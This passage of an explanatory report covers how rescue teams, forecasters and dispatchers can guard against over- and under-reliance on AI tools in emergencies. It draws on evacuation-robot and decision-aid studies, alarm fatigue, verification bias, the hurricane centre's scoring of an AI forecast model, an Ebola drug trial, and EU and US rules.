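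A second reviewer would close the gap, as would flying more slowly, which covers less ground, or raising the detector's alarm threshold, which misses more people. Cutting each check to 15 seconds would also work in theory, but the team should first test whether operators catch as many errors at that speed. It should also plan for the busiest ten minutes, because marks arrive in bursts when the drone crosses a crowded street.

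### Following a faulty guide

People may follow a machine in an emergency even when they are free to disagree with it. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports an experiment at Georgia Tech in which a robot led 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. Half saw it guide badly on the way. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) explains that a hidden researcher controlled the robot, sometimes steering it into the wrong room and twice round in a circle. While each volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the robot then pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, all 26 volunteers followed the robot instead of leaving through the door they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

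The researchers then tried worse robots on 16 more people. One robot broke down on the way to the room, and an experimenter told the volunteers so. Another stayed immobilised, and a third pointed during the "fire" to a dark room that furniture blocked. Paul Robinette, who led the study, gave the totals in an NPR interview, which WUSF carried as *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016). Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two stood beside it and three went to the front door. Since the first 26 all followed, 11 of the other 16 must have done so too. The researchers found that only mistakes during the emergency itself put anyone off, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

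These are small numbers. All 13 people who had seen the robot perform badly in the main experiment followed it, but as many as one in five such people might refuse, by the 95% bound used earlier for detector tests. The volunteers were mostly students, who may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought it was part of the task. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, adds that they gave the fire low scores for realism and that few of them noticed the exit sign. Those who didn't notice the sign couldn't weigh it against the robot, so the result may reflect inattention as much as trust.

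A later experiment supports the main finding. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This result does not necessarily apply to a robot that people have just watched fail.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found a different result when they asked people online to escape from a virtual maze against the clock, with or without a robot guide. After poor guidance, stated trust in the robot fell by 53%, and people who no longer trusted it mostly chose to do without it in the next round. They made that choice before the round began, with no smoke and nothing else to attend to. An operator who can judge a tool sensibly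 at a desk may therefore fail to do so in an emergency. But nobody has run these experiments in a real fire, and Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns against assuming that laboratory results show how people react in one.

### Advice under a deadline

The evacuation studies counted how many people followed a machine. Several newer experiments record each person's own answer before giving advice, which shows when the advice corrects a mistake and when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice, and a tool's users can do both on the same day.

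In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed pairs of faces to 129 people for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the result from a simulated recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

The advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with the largest gain at two seconds. When participants switched to the system's answer, they corrected 1,513 mistakes and replaced 138 right answers with wrong ones, a ratio of about eleven to one. The system's ratio of right to wrong answers was twelve to one, so participants seem to have been barely able to tell its good advice from its bad. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer it gave.

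This doesn't mean a rescue team should drop its human check. Hua and colleagues' participants were untrained, and the faces were gone by the time the verdict appeared. They had unlimited time to answer and were free to disagree, but they could check the verdict only against their memory. A drone operator who hears "person on the school roof" without seeing the picture also can't check the claim against the image.

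Time pressure made people rely on the system more. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8% after a ten-second look. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its starting level at two seconds and by 31% at ten. The difference between those two drops could be chance, because each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. They had a time limit for half the images. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct first judgement after seeing wrong AI advice. The time limit didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. People with more professional experience relied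 on the AI less.

Older studies had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely on machines more or less. Most newer experiments find that people rely on them more, which helps if the tool is better than the person. Results are still mixed on whether people also accept a larger share of the tool's errors. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that people under time pressure accepted more wrong advice and also made less use of correct advice.

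People also defer to bad advice when they have no deadline. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people label the targets of a simulated drone strike as enemies or civilians. A robot that described itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed 58.3% of their choices, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance. They never learned which answers were right, and search crews often don't either, because nobody may ever find out that a discarded mark was a person.

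Telling operators that lives depend on them probably won't stop them from following a tool's wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer over their decisions but still tended to defer more often to wrong advice. The problem extends beyond image tools. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong.

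### Alarms that people ignore

Most rescue tools look for something rare, so most of their alarms can be false even if the tools are accurate. Suppose one emergency call in 1,000 concerns a cardiac arrest, and a detector catches 95% of the arrests but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other calls. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 arrests and raise 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900 calls. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, would be right.

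If *b* is the share of calls that are real cases, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

All the rows below except the last use invented numbers.

| Situation | Real cases | Caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 2% |
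| Detector catches everything | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Far fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| Exercise with many casualties | 1 in 20 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Copenhagen emergency calls | 1 in 152 | 85% | 2.6% | 18% |

Catching more of the real cases hardly changes the result, but cutting false alarms changes it a lot. An operator used to exercises in which half of all alarms are real may stop believing the tool when only 2% are. At a minute per alarm, operators would also spend about 54 minutes checking for every arrest the detector in the first row finds.

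*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond slowly or not at all after many false alarms. Robinette told NPR that people pay little attention to fire alarms for this reason. Alarm fatigue is partly a sensible response to experience, but someone who ignores all 5,090 alarms also ignores the 95 real ones.

The Copenhagen figures come from *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), a randomised trial of a model that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and updated its estimate every second. When the model flagged a suspected arrest, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without, a difference that could easily be chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest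 in both groups, although the model raised its alerts some 20 seconds sooner.

The alerts may still have helped. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. The results are roughly compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly seven points. Dispatchers probably did so well without alerts because the trial compared only calls that the model had flagged, which tend to be clearer. Across all calls, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests and the model recognised 85%.

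Still, dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite a correct alert on the screen. Alarm fatigue is a plausible reason, since more than four in five alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues also regret giving the dispatchers too little training, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool gave no reasons for its alerts. The trial can't show how much each of these contributed. If dispatchers in both groups had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each extra arrest. A city might accept the extra ambulances, but obeying every alert would remove the human check.

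The evacuees may have followed a bad guide because they got only one instruction and knew nothing about the fire. The dispatchers may have passed over good alerts because they had seen many false ones and could hear the caller for themselves. On a flood team, the same operator could make both mistakes in one day, trusting the detector too much in the first hour and too little in the fourth.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

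The evidence that these failures happen is much stronger than the evidence that any countermeasure prevents them. A common suggestion is for people to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Participants in both the face-matching and drone-strike experiments did this, and wrong advice still changed many of their answers. But neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the step may have helped somewhat. A team can test this with its own operators by copying the design of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which compares people who judge before they see wrong advice with people who judge afterwards.

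Deciding first can't help when the operator and the AI make the same mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the pathology experiment to study this case in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Experts whose first estimate was wrong followed the AI more closely when its wrong estimate was near their own. Agreement between the operator and the detector is therefore weaker confirmation than it feels, especially in glare that would mislead both.

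The step also takes time. An operator who sees only marked pictures already knows what the detector found, so the team would have to hide the marks and mix in unmarked pictures. With equal numbers of each, checking would take 80 minutes instead of 40. It makes more sense to keep the step for a few serious decisions. For example, before sending a boat into fast water, the commander could look at the picture with the marks hidden and say what is in it.

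### Showing input quality

Robinette suggests that a robot should tell people when it may not be working properly. For the detector, that could mean showing the age and resolution of each picture beside the mark. The evidence on giving people more information is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work showing that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. Otherwise, they may make the machine more persuasive. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people in a simulated evacuation more likely to follow a robot when the crowd was going another way.

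A number such as "picture 70 seconds old" is probably safer than a paragraph on why the detector flagged a person, because the operator can quickly compare it with the limit on the card. The warning should appear with the mark it concerns. Some of the Georgia Tech volunteers followed the robot even though they had heard minutes earlier that it was broken. In Wagner's simulated evacuations, messages meant to restore trust worked much better just before people chose an exit than right after the robot's mistake. Timing may matter in the same way for warnings meant to lower trust, but those simulations didn't test them.

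### Practising with planted errors

Training that uses only correct outputs may do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The system was simulated and had an unusually high error rate, so these results don't predict how often errors would occur in a clinic, but they do show that experience alone is not enough protection.

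The evidence for planting errors in training is indirect. In the virtual mazes, bad guidance reduced trust, but in the staged fire only mistakes made during the emergency had any effect. The team should therefore plant errors in the task itself, with the clock running and the radio busy. It could reuse the damaged recordings from its earlier tests and add a few marks on debris. Some runs should contain almost no people, so that operators get used to long stretches of false marks.

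The trainer should count wrong marks accepted and correct marks rejected separately. Suppose an exercise has 80 correct marks and 20 wrong ones. An operator who accepts every mark judges 80 of them correctly, and so does an operator who rejects 15 of the wrong marks and 15 of the correct ones. The first operator needs practice in doubting the detector, while the second has discarded 15 marks that showed real people.

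### A separate person to run the tool

The Copenhagen dispatchers had to judge each alert while questioning a frightened caller and deciding what to send. A separate person could have given the alert full attention, but no trial seems to have tested this arrangement in emergency work, so the main argument for it is the time budget. If the flood team gives the marks to a reviewer with no other duties and 55 free minutes an hour, the reviewer can do the 40 minutes of checking and still have some time for bursts of marks. Taking that reviewer from the 24 searchers would lengthen the four-hour hand search by about ten minutes.

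This arrangement has risks because each message passes through one more person and the commander may assume that the reviewer has caught every error. The reviewer should say with each report whether the sighting of a person is certain or only possible. The commander may not ask, since emergency managers in Florida cared more about speed than accuracy. People also get worse at checking images the longer they do it, so the reviewer needs a trained replacement.

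## Measuring the tool while the emergency is under way

A team with a trained operator and a stop card still doesn't know how well the detector is working today, over this water and in this light. *In-event evaluation* means measuring a tool's performance while it is being used in an emergency. This is harder than testing the tool beforehand, because nobody knows yet where the stranded people are and everyone at the scene has more urgent work.

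### The procedure

Before the drone takes off, the team should write down a question that simple counting can settle, such as "Are at least 75% of the reports that reach the commander correct?" "Is the detector any good?" is too vague. The same sheet should state the stopping rule and how often the checker will apply it, because repeated checks raise the chance of a wrong verdict. If one look at the results has a one in twenty chance of giving a wrong verdict, five looks at a growing record have about a one in seven chance of giving at least one.

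Crews have to keep searching some blocks without the detector's marks, as a baseline. If crews find few people all afternoon, the detector may be failing, or most residents may have left before the flood. The results from the baseline blocks help to show which.

The checker should log each output before anyone knows whether it was right. A log written in the evening tends to make the tool look more accurate than it was, because the checker may record a vague shape on a roof as "person, reported" once a boat has found someone there. The checker should also look at some places that the detector didn't mark.

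The software version must stay fixed for the day. If the supplier updates the detector at noon, the count has to start again, because the morning's results came from a different version. The person doing the measuring must have no other task, because an operator who is also flying the drone will remember only the dramatic marks.

### Verification bias

Suppose the drone has taken 2,000 pictures, each of different ground, and the detector has marked 40 of them. Crews check all 40 and find a person at 30, so 75% of the marks are right. That figure would be the same whether the other 1,960 pictures showed ten people or ninety, but the detector would have found three-quarters of the people in the pictures in the first case and a quarter in the second.

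This is *verification bias*. In medicine, it arises when only patients with a positive test get the biopsy that settles the diagnosis, so nobody discovers the cancers the test missed. A search team that checks only the places the tool marked can count false alarms but not misses, however many places it checks.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unmarked pictures. If the checker opens 100 of the 1,960 and finds one person, the best estimate is that the detector missed about 20 people and found 30 of 50. But that estimate is very rough, because one person in 100 pictures is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, or about 90 missed people. At 20 seconds a picture, the sample also takes more than half an hour. A team with less time can sample only the places where people are most likely to be, such as roofs in the priority blocks, as long as it doesn't apply the result to the rest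 of the town.

The crews can often supply a better measure with little extra work, because they search every block anyway. If they come across 12 people in blocks the drone has already covered, and the detector had marked eight of them, it missed a third. The checker must leave out people whom crews found by following a mark, because the detector marked all of them and including them would make its miss rate look too low.

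### Adding live results to earlier ones

Early in a search, the checker has too few live results to judge the detector by, but the team also has results from its exercises. The simplest way to combine the two is to add the counts. Suppose eight of the detector's reports were right in exercises and two were wrong, and the first two live spot checks find one right and one wrong. The live checks alone would give an alarming 50%, but the combined count is 9 right out of 12, or exactly 75%, so the detector stays on.

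After ten live checks, five reports were right and five were wrong:

(8 + 5) ÷ (10 + 10) = 13 ÷ 20 = 65%

That is below the card's 75% floor, so crews stop using the detector. The card's own rule, which counts only live reports, would have stopped its use at the fourth false one. The stop doesn't prove that the detector is bad, because a standard calculation from these counts still gives about a one-in-six chance that its true rate is above 75%. But crews are already searching by hand, so a mistaken stop does them little harm.

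Simply adding the live checks to the exercise results can hide a recent drop in accuracy when the exercise record is large. With 80 right and 20 wrong in exercises, the same ten live checks bring the total to 85 right out of 110, or 77%, and the detector would stay on even though half of the reports checked today were false. If the detector were still right 80% of the time, five or more false reports in ten would occur only about 3% of the time. It is more likely that something has changed since the exercises.

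A team can allow for this by giving earlier results less weight. At a weight of one tenth, the 80 and 20 count as 8 and 2, and the answer is 65% again. Earlier results should get little weight if the water, light or camera differs from today's, and none if the supplier has since retrained the model. They should also get less if the exercises packed many people into a small area, which makes any detector look better than it is. The team should choose the weight before launch, because someone who has already seen the live results can pick a weight that gives either answer.

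### How the US National Hurricane Center keeps score

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has measured an AI model in this way over two hurricane seasons. The NHC issues a new forecast every six hours of each tropical storm's position and wind strength up to five days ahead.

The model comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Before the 2025 season, a team at Colorado State University evaluated it and found it at least as good as the best models then in operation. Google DeepMind (2025) quotes the team saying it looked forward to confirming this on real-time forecasts. MeriTalk reports that the US weather agency committed to evaluating the model routinely and publishing the results.

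Wallace Hogsett, NHC's science officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the centre tested AI models before using any for operational decisions, then began to consult them alongside its other models as forecasters gained experience. That use began in late June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026, NHC added the DeepMind model to some of its *consensus aids*, which blend the forecasts of several models. The model gained influence in steps, but unlike in shadow running, forecasters could see and use its output throughout the live trial.

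NHC's annual *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores the centre's forecasts against a reconstruction of each storm's path made after the event. If forecasters issue a special update between regular forecasts, the report still scores the original. It compares models only on cases that all of them forecast, so skipping hard cases can't improve a model's score. It also counts only model output that forecasters had in time. For example, the main American model finishes its noon run about an hour after the official noon forecast goes out, so the report uses an adjusted version of the previous run. NHC also avoids verification bias, because a storm's path becomes known regardless of the forecast.

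The baseline is a simple formula that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no information about today's atmosphere. The report measures *skill* against it:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The 2025 wind forecasts show why the baseline has to keep running. The official three-day forecast of Atlantic wind strength was wrong by 15.8 knots on average, 45% more than over the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose by 65%, because several storms strengthened very fast, so the official forecast's skill rose from 43% to 50%. Without the baseline, the larger error would have looked like a serious decline.

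### The 2025 scores

The table gives average errors in the forecast position of Atlantic storms in 2025, converted from nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Baseline | Official forecast | DeepMind model | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 76 km | 38 km | 36 km | 193 |
| 24 | 164 km | 58 km | 49 km | 170 |
| 48 | 354 km | 91 km | 77 km | 135 |
| 72 | 544 km | 151 km | 123 km | 103 |
| 96 | 699 km | 211 km | 207 km | 78 |
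| 120 | 794 km | 312 km | 321 km | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the DeepMind model slightly outperformed the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. Whether "slightly" is fair depends on the measure. At 72 hours, the model's error was 18% smaller, but its skill was 77%, compared with 72% for the official forecast. On wind strength, the two forecasts were about equal at most time ranges, and the official forecast was better at 12 hours.

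The comparison leaves out the season's first two storms because the model wasn't yet available. Output from some other AI models did not reliably reach forecasters on time. A rescue team should report such gaps just as openly.

The official forecast also does not show how NHC would have done without AI, because forecasters were reading the DeepMind output when they wrote it. The consensus aids are a cleaner comparison for 2025, because the centre did not add the model to them until 2026. At 72 hours, the best aid was off by 162 km and the model by 123 km. Some aids now include the model, so the centre can repeat that comparison only if it keeps a consensus aid without it.

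The model also changed over time. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* notes that Google updated the part of the system that tracks storms in September 2025, which may have affected some of the scores. In 2026 the model began to produce up to 1,000 scenarios per storm instead of 50. The 2025 figures are therefore good evidence about the model as it was then, but forecasters now use a slightly different version. The updates probably helped NHC more than the loss of clean data hurt it, but a team with a handful of searches a year can't handle a version change so easily.

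The centre deserves credit for publishing a table in which a company's model beats the centre's own staff. But Hogsett says in the Q&A that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model when verified over multiple storms. That may be true over a longer period, but it doesn't match the 2025 Atlantic track errors for forecasts up to four days ahead.

### Why 240 forecasts are not 240 tests

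NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but for only 13 storms. Three-day forecasts issued at noon and 6 p.m. the same day overlap by 66 hours. If a model misjudges the winds steering a storm, it will probably get both forecasts wrong.

The correction that reduced 300 lake pictures to about 19 trials applies here too. Each storm had about 18 forecasts. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between errors for the same storm, the 240 forecasts count as about 25 independent tests, or 13 if the correlation is 1.

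One storm can therefore shift a whole season's average. Hurricane Melissa alone raised the main American model's Atlantic track errors by 20 to 30% for forecasts four to seven days ahead, according to Local 10. A model that happened to forecast Melissa well would have gained a similar advantage.

Counting storms instead of forecasts gives a more realistic sample size. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) does this for FGN, a DeepMind weather model, and finds that it predicted storm positions better than the leading European physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms. This result is very unlikely to be luck. But the comparison left out 12 of the evaluation's 53 storms, and the evaluation also found that the winds FGN predicted were too weak.

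### Melissa, Isaias and judging by one storm

In October 2025, when Melissa was still weak, forecasts from older models varied between a weak storm over Haiti and a much stronger one over Jamaica. Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that, five days ahead, the company's model gave an 80% chance that Melissa would hit Jamaica at Category 5, the highest class. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* shows that NHC's forecasters at first predicted Category 4, five days ahead, and then Category 5 nearly three days ahead. Melissa hit Jamaica at Category 5 and killed 45 people there.

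The model gave the best forecasts of Melissa's path. For the storm's strength, the official forecast had smaller errors than all the models up to four days ahead, so the forecasters did better by weighing the AI's output against other evidence than they would have by copying it.

Relying on the DeepMind model was riskier for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Three days before landfall, the main physics-based models forecast that it would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi, while the DeepMind model forecast Florida. NHC followed the DeepMind model closely from its first advisory. The hurricane came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October, and at least four people died. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) ("Google's AI model got Hurricane Isaias's path right") also reports that NHC's own forecast of the storm's strength was 20 to 40% more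 accurate than the model's.

While the storm was still at sea, NHC director Michael Brennan explained the decision in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. He said the physics-based models' forecasts kept changing from one run to the next, the AI models were steadier, and the AI guidance had been reliable so far. A forecaster could give these reasons before knowing the outcome, so they are better evidence of sound judgement than the forecast's success.

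Hogsett says staff don't like to judge a model's overall value by one success or failure. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind representative gave the same warning about Melissa. In the 2026 season, the model did poorly on the path of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific, according to Brennan, and someone who had seen only that storm would have dropped it. Seeing only Isaias would have led them to trust it too much. For Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, the model had the smallest average error, but its forecast track shifted from run to run, and a former NHC branch chief thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

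A long record matters more because forecasters can't inspect how the model reaches its forecast. The meteorologist Michael Lowry says of AI models in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), "We don't know why they might get a forecast right". With a physics-based model, a forecaster can at least check whether the simulated storm behaves sensibly.

### Good on track, useless on strength

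The European weather centre's AI model had smaller hurricane track errors in 2025 than its physics-based version. Its wind strength forecasts were no better than the baseline that uses no information about the current atmosphere. Lowry, writing for Local 10, attributes this largely to coarse training data in which hurricanes weaken too quickly. Google's developers avoided the problem by also training their model on records of past hurricanes' strength.

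A single overall grade would have hidden this. An evacuation planner who trusted the model because its tracks were good could have prepared the right county, but for a storm unlike the one that arrived. The flood team likewise needs to count separately how often the tool finds people and how often it identifies the roof they are on.

The European centre introduced a correction in August 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that in tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the error in strength to about a third of its previous size. The developers already knew how those storms had turned out, and the correction didn't yet cover the model's multiple-scenario version, which forecasters rely on more. Lowry advised continued caution for the rest of the season.

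### A drug trial during an Ebola outbreak

Forecasters can compare models by running all of them on every storm. A search team can't compare tools this way because it can search a block for the first time only once. Doctors, who can't compare four treatments on one patient, deal with the same problem by assigning treatments at random.

Researchers tested four drugs during the Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* reports that the trial started only four months after the authorities declared the outbreak. Patients had an equal chance of getting each drug. One of them, ZMapp, served as the control because an earlier trial had already studied it. The trial mainly measured how many patients died within 28 days.

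| Drug | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|
| ZMapp (control) | 50% |
| Remdesivir | 53% |
| mAb114 | 35% |
| REGN-EB3 | 34% |

These figures come from *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection*, which puts the death rate for the whole outbreak at about 67%. Without a control group, doctors could have compared the death rate for each drug with that 67% and concluded that all four saved lives. That comparison would have been misleading, because patients who reach a treatment centre differ from those who don't and also get other care there. A later pooled analysis, *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, confirmed the advantage of the two better drugs but found it very uncertain whether ZMapp reduces deaths. A rescue team makes the same mistake if it judges a tool by comparing the results of today's search with those from last year's flood.

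The researchers had planned to enroll 725 patients. An independent board reviewed interim results against a threshold fixed in advance. On 9 August 2019, with data from 499 patients, it recommended stopping the trial early, according to ENN. REGN-EB3 had crossed the threshold and mAb114 also looked clearly better, so later patients were to get one of those two. By then 681 people had enrolled.

Random assignment gave about half the patients one of the two weaker drugs. If their death rate had matched that of the other patients, nearly 60 fewer of them would have died. Nobody knew beforehand which drugs were weaker, and without the comparison doctors might have gone on giving them for years. Stopping the trial early limited the harm, but the researchers could do so only because they had written the stopping rule in advance. NIH (2019) reports that they kept the trial going through power failures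 and violent attacks that forced staff and patients to evacuate, which suggests that careful measurement is possible in an emergency.

A flood team can sometimes draw lots too. Suppose the drone can cover only half the blocks before crews reach them. Among blocks of equal priority, the commander can choose at random which ones it covers, and the rest become the baseline. This withholds no help, because the drone couldn't have covered every block in time anyway. Twelve blocks in one flood will prove very little, so the team would have to repeat this over many searches or share results with other teams. If the commander has a good reason to think one block needs the drone more, that block should get it and be left out of the comparison.

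### Emergency use outside a trial

Before the trial began, Congolese patients could already get the four drugs under *monitored emergency use* (MEURI) rules, which the World Health Organization (WHO) drew up in response to the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic. According to WHO's *Off-label use of medicines for COVID-19*, doctors may offer an unproven treatment outside a trial if no proven one exists, a trial can't start immediately and the patient consents. They must also monitor its use and share the results promptly. *Ethical Dimensions of Public Health Actions and Policies* lists further conditions, including early evidence that the treatment is safe and works, approval by an ethics committee, and the means to reduce the risks.

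The first condition matters for rescue teams because hand searching already works, if imperfectly. By analogy, the rules would support using an unproven detector to supplement the hand search but not to replace it. The consent rule doesn't fit rescue work well, since nobody can ask people on roofs whether they agree.

WHO's fuller guidance, *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022), makes contributing to evidence one of the four parts of the framework. That duty is easy to neglect in a crisis. Monitored use also provides limited evidence. In the Congo it had no control group, so the trial was needed to show which two drugs were better than the others. Similarly, a rescue team that keeps careful notes on a detector but has no baseline may learn how the detector breaks without learning whether it helps.

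### The log and the review

A useful log records each sighting from the picture to the result. This invented extract shows four outcomes that the team needs to tell apart.

| Picture taken | Detector | Operator | What crews found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:04 | Person on school roof | Reported at 13:08 | A woman, at 13:31 |
| 13:09 | Person in car park | Reported at 13:13 | A floating jacket |
| 13:16 | Person in tree | Discarded | A boy, at 14:15 |
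| 13:22 | No mark | Never saw the picture | A man on a shed, at 13:50 |

A log that lists only marks would not include the last row. To fill it in, someone has to take each person the crews found, identify the pictures that covered that place, and check what the detector did with them. The third row matters because the detector was right and the operator was wrong, so retraining the model wouldn't help. The log should also record the software version, every stop and override, and any period when the link was down. The team should keep the original pictures so that it can run a later version of the detector on them.

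The review should happen within a few days, while people still remember why they did things. Someone who didn't run the tool should do the counting. The supplier can help explain a failure but shouldn't decide what counts as one. The reviewer then compares the results with the question on the sheet and reports the answer even if it is unwelcome. NHC does this with its yearly targets. Its goal for the 48-hour Atlantic track error in 2025 was 52 nautical miles, and Cangialosi and colleagues report that the centre narrowly missed it, with an error of 53.4.

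The review also sets the starting point for the next search. If nothing has changed, the flood detector starts with 13 reports right and 7 wrong, or 65%. It stays off until further tests bring it back to 75%, which would take at least eight more correct reports.

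## Who may authorise use, and under which rules

Even if the detector passes further tests, the flood team will still need permission to launch it. The agency running the search must agree, the aviation authority controls the airspace, and a regulator may have to approve the software. These permissions can take weeks, but the team had six hours of daylight. European and US rules include exceptions for such cases, but each exception covers different tools and users.

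### Dispatch and triage under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Under point 5(d) of Annex III, these include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, fire or medical services or sets priorities among them, or triages emergency patients (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). EENA, the European emergency-number association, notes in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that the Act doesn't ban these systems.

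Whether the flood detector belongs in this class depends on what it is used for. Marking a shape on a roof is probably outside the class, but ranking blocks for the crews comes close to setting dispatch priorities. Under the Act, classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, which includes what the sales material promises, so a brochure that offers to "send crews where they are needed first" could make a simple detector high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for each listed use, without presenting them as exhaustive.

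The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called *conformity assessment*. For most dispatch and triage tools, the provider does this itself by checking its own quality system and technical documents. A triage tool that is also a medical device follows the procedure for medical devices. A CE mark on a dispatch tool therefore does not show that anyone independent has tested it, so a buyer still needs the test report described earlier. Before a public authority starts using the system, it must also register that use in an EU database.

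*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Providers and users must support AI training for their staff |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for dispatch, emergency calls and triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
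| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a dispatch tool before December 2027, later units of the same model get the same grace period as long as the design stays unchanged. A fire service could therefore buy such a tool in 2029 and find that the high-risk duties don't yet apply to it. A significant change to the design ends the grace period.

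### The European exception when life is at risk

Article 46 of the Act, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, allows exceptions to conformity assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 130* explains that a national market surveillance authority may authorise a system that hasn't been through the assessment for exceptional reasons, including the protection of life and health. In duly justified situations, a civil protection authority may start using a specific high-risk system before it is authorised, provided it requests authorisation during or after the use without undue delay.

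A recital explains a law but doesn't set its detailed conditions. Recital 130 gives no time limit for an authorisation and no grounds for ending one, so an agency that plans to use the exception has to get both from Article 46. The agency should also keep its fallback ready, because an authority can refuse a request made after use has begun.

Only law enforcement and civil protection authorities may act before receiving authorisation, which excludes a vendor or volunteer group acting alone. No dispatch tool needs this exception yet, because the classification rules don't apply until December 2027.

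### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies such as FEMA and the Forest Service follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It does not cover county fire departments or volunteer search teams, though state law or grant terms may impose similar duties on them.

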